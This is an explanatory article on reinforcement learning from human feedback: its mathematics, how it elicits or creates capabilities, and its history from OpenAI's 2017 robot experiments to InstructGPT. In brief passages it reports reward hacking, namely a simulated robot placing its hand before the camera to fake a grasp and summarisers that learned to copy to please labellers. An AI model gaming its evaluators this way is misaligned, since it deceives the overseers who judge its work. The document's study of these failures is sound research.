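# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a source of new capabilities in language models, and its economic impact

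## What a language model learns from text, and how training on human preferences changes it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Its best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each uses a large language model, a neural network that generates text, which developers train in stages. The first and usually the largest stage, pretraining, fits the network to a huge body of existing text. Everything after that is called post-training, which includes RLHF. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

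Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates chosen example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's answers without relying on human opinion, for instance by running a unit test on code or comparing a result with a known answer. A commercial chatbot has usually gone through both of these as well as RLHF, which makes it hard to say what RLHF contributed by itself. Two claims depend on that contribution: that RLHF gave language models abilities they lacked, and that it was decisive for their commercial success. The first claim is ambiguous because "ability" can mean several things, which the mathematics of the method helps to distinguish.

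### Predicting text

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

In pretraining, the network predicts the next token at each position in real documents. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. The average on text kept out of training is called the pretraining loss, a common measure of how good the trained network is. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a 2026 course on post-training, gives the usual amount of training text as between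 5 trillion and more than 50 trillion tokens. The objective isn't specific to chemistry or programming, but the next word of a chemistry textbook depends on chemistry, and the next line of a program depends on what the program does, so a network that predicts such text well has to learn a good deal of both.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues documents. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A base model might follow it with the same question about Germany, and then about Italy. This is a sensible prediction, because a bare question like that often appears in a quiz or worksheet, where the next line is another question.

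A base model can still have the knowledge needed to answer a question. Lambert also gives Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The continuation mentions George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and ends with scraps of calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Tülu 3 went through SFT, training on preferences and a round of verifiable rewards, so the contrast illustrates the effect of post-training as a whole, not of RLHF alone. A user can also get answers from a base model by writing a few questions with their answers above the new question, because the most likely continuation of that document is another answer.

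A second mismatch would remain even with perfect prediction, because people write text of every quality and a perfect predictor would reproduce the whole mixture, including the errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes but write code like the rare good programmer. And a model that knows about a misconception held by half of all people should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

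### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version of RLHF, which OpenAI used to make its InstructGPT models. People first write demonstrations, which are good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the base model on them by SFT. The loss is the same as in pretraining, though developers now usually compute it only on the answer's tokens. They now also put each example in a fixed template, with special markers for where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. After enough examples, the model's most likely continuation of a user's message is a reply.

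In SFT, each demonstration supplies a single target, and any departure from it raises the loss, whether it is a harmless synonym or a factual error. Someone also has to be able to write the target, and judging is often easier than writing. Plenty of people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name this as one of the main advantages of RLHF.

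So in the second step the SFT model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which is better. From many such verdicts the developer fits a reward model. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, one that yields a single number for the whole answer instead of probabilities for the next token. The fitting minimises the pairwise logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim C}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

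Here $C$ is the collection of human comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that the person preferred and the other answer $y_l$. The number $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\phi$ is the set of its parameters, which training adjusts. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

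The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal, and a 73% chance if it scores 1 point higher. If the person prefers an answer that scored 2 points higher, which the model had given an 88% chance, the loss is small, at 0.13. If the preferred answer scored 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. Only the differences between scores have meaning, since adding 10 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss.

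### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The third step is trial and error. The language model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that tries to keep each single update small. The objective is:

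$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ when the prompt is $x$. $D$ is a set of prompts, and the average now runs over prompts from $D$ and answers that the model itself generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model this step starts from, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. For a given prompt it equals the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the new model's answers, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how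 much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

The penalty is there for two reasons. First, the reward model was trained only on the kind of answer the SFT model produces. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, so a language model that maximised them could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Second, the penalty would be needed even if the reward were flawless. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a model that maximises reward alone ends up putting all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, so without a tie it would answer the same request for a poem with the same poem every time.

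### The ideal solution, with numbers

The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective for a given prompt gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

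Suppose a prompt has one good answer, to which the starting model gives a probability of 0.02. The good answer has a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Multiplying the old probability by $e^{1/0.2} = e^5 \approx 148$ gives the good answer a weight of 2.97, while the other answers together keep their weight of 0.98. The good answer's new probability is 2.97 / (2.97 + 0.98), or about 0.75, up from 0.02.

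It stops at 0.75 because of the penalty. Going to 0.99 would increase the reward, but the KL divergence would grow from about 2.4 to 3.8, and the reward minus the penalty would fall from 0.27 to 0.23.

Now let the good answer start at one in a million. The factor is still 148, and the result is about 0.015%, which no user would ever notice. Start it at zero and it stays at zero, since 148 times nothing is nothing. How much of this depends on $\beta$ becomes clear from other values, with the reward advantage still at 1:

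| Probability before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.3% | 75% | over 99.99% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On paper, then, a weak enough penalty can make even a one-in-a-million answer routine. Only the bottom row holds whatever the setting.

Real training only approximates this ideal solution. A neural network may be unable to represent the target distribution exactly, as Korbak and colleagues note. The formula also covers every possible answer, whereas training uses only the answers the model generates. A one-in-a-million answer has roughly a 10% chance of appearing at all in 100,000 samples. If it never appears, its reward never enters the calculation, and the 99.8% in the table remains theoretical. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats PPO as one approximate optimiser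 of the objective.

Training can also go further than the formula suggests. The formula treats each prompt separately, but one set of parameters serves all prompts, so practice on easy problems may raise the probability of steps that hard problems need. A developer can also repeat the procedure, using the newly trained model as the next reference. Each ideal round at $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies the odds by 148, so three rounds would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to about 77%.

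Some developers leave the penalty out. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the same course that many recipes for reasoning models dropped it, as did several 2026 recipes for agents that use tools. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when $\beta$ is zero, the objective contains no reference to the starting model. The formula above then no longer applies. The starting model still matters in practice, because training begins with it and adjusts it based on what it generates.

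When the penalty is in place, the same solution holds for human preferences and verifiable rewards. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the two differ only in where the reward comes from. This difference is important because a reward model can favour a right answer over a wrong one only if the people who made the comparisons could tell them apart, while a unit test doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge code.

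### Three meanings of "new capability"

Someone who says that training gave a model a new capability may mean any of three quite different changes, and the arithmetic above applies to all three.

Training may have made an existing behaviour reliable. If the starting model gives the good answer 30% of the time, training with the same reward and $\beta$ raises that to 98%. For most requests, replying to a question instead of extending a list of questions is probably a behaviour of this kind. In such cases the starting model could already produce the behaviour, but not reliably enough to build a product on.

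Training may instead have made a rare success common, as in the rise in success rate from 0.02 to 0.75. In one sense the ability isn't new, because anyone who sampled the old model a hundred times and could recognise a good answer would very likely have found one. But it would seem new to a user who had tried the old model only a few times and concluded that it couldn't do the task.

The last possibility is a task that was out of reach, where the starting probability of success was one in a million, far less, or zero. The strongest reading of the claim that RLHF creates abilities depends on this case.

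Elicitation usually refers to behaviours the starting model already produces, reliably or rarely, and capability creation to tasks it could not solve within any feasible number of attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) explains why the test is feasibility rather than zero probability. A language model's last operation, the softmax, gives every token some probability, so almost any text has a probability above zero, even a correct proof of an unsolved theorem. The paper proposes the concept of accessible support, which is the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice, given limits on sampling, search and training. The boundary depends on those limits, since a model that can't solve a task in a hundred attempts may solve it in a million. A claim that training created a capability is therefore incomplete without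 them.

Long tasks also blur the boundary between eliciting an ability and creating one. If a job takes ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the whole job about six times in a million. If training raises each step to 98%, the model completes the job 82% of the time. Training has only elicited the ability to do each step, but the model can now usually finish a job it almost never finished before. This works only if the training signal reaches the individual steps, because a model that almost never finishes the job would almost never earn a reward for finishing it. Li and Liu describe such tasks as lying behind barriers. They argue that crossing a barrier requires changing how the model produces its attempts, through rewards for useful intermediate steps, a search that keeps promising partial solutions, or tools that bring in outside information.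 In their view, reinforcement learning can be part of such a system, but its presence doesn't show that anything new was created.

SFT, though often described as mere imitation, may also teach a model something new if the demonstrations come from an expert or a stronger model, because they can contain text to which the base model gave almost no probability. In the standard procedure, SFT comes before reinforcement learning and produces the reference model, so the "old probability" in the formula already includes whatever the demonstrations taught. An experiment that compares a finished chatbot with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of SFT and reinforcement learning.

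### Counting attempts: pass@k

To tell a rare success from a task out of reach, researchers let a model try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score for a set of problems is the average over the set.

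*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving in a single attempt. The average of these chances, called pass@1, is 36%. Without any change to the model, ten attempts raise the chances of solving each problem at least once to almost 100%, 84% and 5%, for an average (pass@10) of 63%. With a hundred attempts, even the third problem has a 39% chance, and pass@100 is 80%.

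Since nobody knows $p$, it has to come from samples, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues draw $n$ answers per problem (they use 200), count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ out of the $n$ contains at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For a problem with one correct answer among 200 samples, this gives 0.5 at $k = 100$, because a random half of the samples has a 50% chance of including the correct one.

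Pass@100 clearly distinguishes the cases in the worked example. When the model starts with a 0.02 probability of success, its pass@100 is already 87% before any training, so raising its single-attempt success rate to 0.75 lets it do in one try what it could previously do in a hundred. When the starting probability is one in a million, pass@100 is 0.01%.

A gain at $k = 1$ can come with a loss at larger $k$. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a made-up example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 per attempt, the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 53% of them on average and the second 13%. With twenty attempts, the first solves 67% and the second 84%, because the first still has almost no chance of solving one of the problems. If training turned the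 second model into the first, a user who takes one answer per question would get much better results, but a user who can generate twenty and check them would be worse off.

Pass@k requires a way to check answers. This exists for code and much of mathematics but hardly for a letter of condolence, so pass@k is of little use for measuring a large part of what RLHF is meant to improve. It also counts lucky guesses as successes. On a question with four options, blind guessing reaches a pass@10 of 94%. Nor does failure in every sample prove that the probability of success is zero. A model that fails 200 times out of 200 could still have a success rate of about 1.5%. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls measures of this kind the clearest practical stand-in for the diversity of a model's reasoning, but grants that they can't prove a model has found strategies outside its base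 distribution. In 2026, researchers who used these measures still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities.

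## 2017 to 2020: the first results that beat imitation of human examples

When Paul Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he had talked to thought it impractical to train AI systems on human evaluations, because people's time costs too much. A reinforcement learning system at the time could need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone was going to score by hand.

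Christiano later explained that his own interest in the work came from AI safety. Since 2015 he had held that the simplest plausible way to get an AI system to do what people want is to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected problems where people can't judge the consequences of an action, and he wanted to study remedies, such as having other AI systems help the human judges. But the remedies also relied on expensive evaluations, so the basic method had to become affordable before anyone could try them.

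### Simulated robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried reinforcement learning from human feedback on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano had considered starting with feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human judgments would make a stronger case.

Their agent, a neural network that chooses the moves, began by acting at random. From time to time, a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A Bradley-Terry reward model learned from these choices to predict a reward for every moment of play, and a clip's score was the sum of its predicted rewards. The agent trained on these rewards, and as its behaviour changed, the person compared new clips. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) estimated in *Learning through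 human feedback* that the person had to review only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

The team tested the method on eight robotics tasks and seven games that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the game's own score. It is hard to overtake a car by steering at random, so the score gave the ordinary agent little to learn from, whereas people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. Small differences in these results mean little because each result with human feedback came from a single training run.

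The cost was modest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one game cost about $25.

Hidden rewards were used only to check the method, which was meant for behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, and for which nobody has a reward. The best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose body is nothing like a person's. The researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. It learned to flip, land upright and repeat the flip without a demonstration or a hand-written reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip. The robot trained with that reward could flip too, but the researchers found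 its flip much less elegant.

A robot acting at random would almost never perform a string of backflips, so the training created a capability the robot did not already have. The person comparing clips could always prefer the one that looked slightly more like a flip, which let the robot learn long before it first succeeded. Language models differ because pretraining teaches them a great deal before they receive any human feedback.

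Two failures foreshadowed later problems. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that human feedback should continue throughout training.

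In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues combined the method with human demonstrations. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), they first trained the agent on the demonstrations, then treated human play as always better than the agent's in the preference data. That assumption soon looked doubtful for text.

### GPT-2 learns to copy

Christiano thought language was the most important domain for this research. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, an older kind of network than the transformers in today's language models, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and planned to go beyond RLHF by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He started a larger team in 2018. Christiano had hoped to have a language version by mid-2018,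 but it came in September 2019.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on human choices. Hired labellers saw four possible outputs for each prompt and picked the best. The easier tasks were to continue a passage of fiction cheerfully or with vivid description. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices made no clear difference. The small amount of feedback needed suggests that GPT-2 could already write in both styles and only had to learn which one people wanted.

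For the harder task of summarising, the team used 60,000 choices by labellers, collected while the model trained. The texts were posts from the discussion site Reddit and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, all with human-written reference summaries. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the references 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. Taken at face value, these results show that a model trained on judgments had already beaten the human examples by a wide margin.

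The model trained on human feedback wrote its summaries mostly by copying. On Reddit, 71% of the sentences in its summaries came straight from the post, and on news, 98% came from the article. Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other preamble, but GPT-2 already skipped those before the training. Labellers slightly preferred an even cruder method, which was to take the first three sentences of the text. They chose it over the model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

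One advantage of copying is that a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. A model trained by SFT on the reference summaries, which paraphrased and often mixed up names, had only 8 accurate Reddit summaries and 19 accurate news summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so the model may have learned to copy because that was the safest way to satisfy the instructions.

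In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the human reference summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. The team read the references and found them accurate and better at conveying the main point. Their explanation was that labellers wanted to work fast, and it is quick to check whether a summary copies. Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, but labellers still preferred the model that copied more at least 74% of the time.

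Collecting feedback throughout training had made this harder to catch. Labels had to come back within about half an hour, and the team often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had finished. The task was also ambiguous. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four options, compared with 25% by chance, and with the labellers only about 40% of the time.

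The 96% therefore reflects the labellers' habits more than the quality of the summaries. A reward model learns whatever its labellers reward, including their shortcuts, and if the same people then grade the result, they are likely to reward those shortcuts again. A coding error showed how literally the method follows its labels. In a run meant to produce cheerful text, the error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English but was trained to get the lowest possible rating. Because the instructions said to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model was writing only such text by the time the researchers woke up.

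### Summarising Reddit posts with better judges

Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarisation with larger models and paid much more attention to the labelling. They filtered about 3 million Reddit posts down to 123,169, each with a summary by its author. About two thirds of these posts concerned relationships. To limit the effect of length on people's judgments, they kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

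OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* used about 80 contractors to compare summaries. The researchers paid them by the hour, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before seeing the original post, labellers wrote down how they interpreted each summary, which exposed ambiguities that reading the post first would have hidden. The team also switched from collecting feedback continuously to collecting it in large batches that it could inspect. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

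The training followed the three steps that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. The team fine-tuned pretrained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, trained reward models on about 64,800 comparisons, and ran PPO with a KL penalty. The labellers then compared each model's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

Human evaluators preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, it was about 70%. That model's summaries tended to be longer, and its figure fell to about 65% after the researchers corrected for length. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate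 human summaries.

A model that perfectly reproduced the mixture of human summaries would win 50% of these comparisons, because its summaries would be indistinguishable from human ones. Always choosing the most likely next token, as these models did in the evaluation, might raise an imitator's win rate somewhat above 50% by avoiding unusual mistakes. But a larger imitator is still trained to reproduce what Reddit users wrote, good or bad, while the reward model could give a higher score to a better summary than any the users had written. The main result was that people can prefer summaries from a model trained on human judgments to the human-written examples it would otherwise have imitated.

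Unlike the 2019 model, which had a similar result, this one did not win by copying. It reused slightly less of the post's wording than the SFT model of the same size. The reward model had also learned something about content, and preferred the original summary 97% of the time over a version in which the researchers had swapped the people's roles. The biggest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes. In one example, a young man asks for advice about his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The SFT model's summary mentions the date and the beach but leaves out that it is his first and that he is nervous. The model trained with human feedback includes both. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries a perfect 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the human references.

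Similarity to the reference summaries would have been a poor guide to these results. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference. On Reddit posts, the models trained with human feedback scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the SFT models.

### From Reddit to the news

Stiennon and colleagues then gave their Reddit models news articles to summarise, without further training. Labellers scored the results from 1 to 7:

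| Source of the summary | Trained on news summaries | Average length (characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, SFT on Reddit | No | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B base model, with examples in the prompt | No | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | No | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, SFT on news | Yes | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference | n/a | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | n/a | 475 | 6.23 |

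Training the larger model to imitate Reddit summaries didn't improve its news summaries, while training it with human feedback on Reddit summaries brought it close to a model trained specifically on news. What it learned from the feedback therefore wasn't specific to Reddit. OpenAI also reports that the model beats the human references once length is taken into account. This finding is weaker because few of the model's summaries were nearly as long as the references, so the correction for length relies on extrapolation.

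The reference summaries were also easily beaten by the article's first three sentences, as in 2019, but this time the researchers examined the labellers' choices and mostly agreed with them. In 20 cases they studied closely, where labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences, the reference left out a key point 13 times and contained information that wasn't in the article 10 times. The references came from the "highlights" on news sites, which often assume that the reader has seen the headline. Some of the labellers' choices in 2019 that looked like bad taste may therefore have been reasonable, at least for news.

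### What the comparison left open

The model beat the reference summaries, but that didn't make it better than a person who summarises carefully. In the 2020 LessWrong discussion *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Rohin Shah noted that the Reddit summaries used as references varied in quality, so beating them didn't imply superhuman performance. OpenAI agreed that its models had probably not reached human level.

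A more serious gap is that the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues shows that expensive judgments beat free examples of mixed quality, but not that they beat equally expensive examples. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the researchers didn't spend a similar amount on having the same people write excellent summaries for a model to imitate, because it would have cost too much. Better examples can improve imitation. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model fine-tuned on summaries that had been improved using written human feedback matched human summaries, winning 51% of comparisons, without reinforcement learning. In 2023 and 2024, researchers studied the formal reasons why judgments might still teach a model more than demonstrations.

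The blogger nostalgebraist raised two further objections in the LessWrong discussion. One was that the final judges seemed to be the same labellers whose preferences had trained the model, so it was no surprise that they preferred it to one not trained on them. The careful labelling weakens this objection. In the final evaluation, labellers agreed with the researchers as often as with each other, although the researchers had trained them to agree.

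The other objection was that the results didn't separate the value of the preference data from the value of reinforcement learning. The 2020 experiments partly addressed this. As an alternative to PPO, the researchers sampled many summaries from the SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers found their summaries about equally good. This suggests that much of the gain came from selecting the better summaries, and that the SFT model could already occasionally produce summaries of that quality. On this evidence, RLHF mostly elicited an existing ability. Optimizing too hard for reward eventually made the summaries worse, which became a research subject in its own right from 2022.

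These results covered only one narrow task, summarising English text in fewer than 48 tokens, and reinforcement learning for the larger model alone took about 320 GPU-days. Christiano nevertheless thought the method now looked ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe later led that work. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work, and Jan Leike took over the team.

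## 2021 to 2022: teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the GPT-2 model in the 2019 experiments. OpenAI's *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020) reported that larger models were much better at picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Customers used this method, called few-shot prompting, when OpenAI gave them access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. OpenAI (2020) described few-shot prompting as a way to "program" the model.

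To sort tweets by mood, for instance, customers typed several labeled tweets, then a new tweet with an empty label. In another example from Ouyang and colleagues, someone who wants a passage in simpler words writes that a second-grader asked what it means, then ends the prompt where the simpler version should start.

GPT-3 often failed to follow direct requests. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike attributed this to the model guessing a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage.

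OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced the InstructGPT models, which customers could ask directly for what they wanted. The paper describing them followed in March and applied the three steps from the summarisation work to nearly any written request.

One pair of outputs in the paper shows both the change and its limits. The prompt asks for a shopping list and then gives a recipe for stuffed zucchini that breaks off before the baking. GPT-3 finished the recipe with an instruction to bake the dish until the cheese melts. InstructGPT began with nearly the same instruction but then wrote the shopping list. The list mistakenly includes zucchini pulp as a separate item and specifies a pound of beef, although the recipe doesn't give an amount.

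### Prompts, answers and rankings

The researchers needed instructions to train on, but customers rarely typed any into GPT-3. So contractors wrote the first ones, some from scratch and some based on what companies had said they wanted to do with the API. OpenAI used SFT to train a first model on the contractors' answers and released it for testing in early 2021. Customers who tried it on OpenAI's experimental web page then supplied real instructions. A notice told them that OpenAI might train on their prompts.

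About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, wrote the answers and judged the models' outputs. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. The three stages used different mixtures of prompts:

| Stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | Total for training |
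|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

At least 96% of the text was in English. Almost half of the prompts for the reward model asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Questions, brainstorming and chat made up most of the rest.

To train the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Across all the prompts, that makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. But pairs from the same prompt share answers, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted: it fitted its training examples too closely to judge new ones well. Processing all the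 pairs from a prompt at once solved the problem and took less computing.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the language model had 175 billion, because larger reward models took more compute and were sometimes unstable in training. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70%. A reward model therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

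The reinforcement learning used PPO and a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.02$. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with a penalty 100 times as strong.

### A small model beats a large one

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time.

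Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline, because nobody who knew how to use it would have typed a bare instruction. So the researchers also tested GPT-3 with a prefix before each prompt to get it to follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and they used the one whose outputs scored highest under the reward model. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with this prefix. In the Bradley-Terry model, the 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points and 71% to a lead of 0.9, so two hours of searching closed about half the gap, and a longer search might have closed more.

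The choice of judges was less of a problem than in the summarisation work, because Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labellers who had played no part in the training and hadn't taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. InstructGPT also kept its advantage on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, even though many of those already included few-shot examples.

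Labellers also found that InstructGPT attempted the right task and respected explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. On closed tasks, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

It also had faults of its own. It offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers suspected that it hedged this way because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

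### How much came from reinforcement learning

Labellers' ratings rose with each step, from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with the prefix, then the SFT model, and finally the models trained with reinforcement learning. In a direct comparison at 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time, so by their standards reinforcement learning improved considerably on imitation alone.

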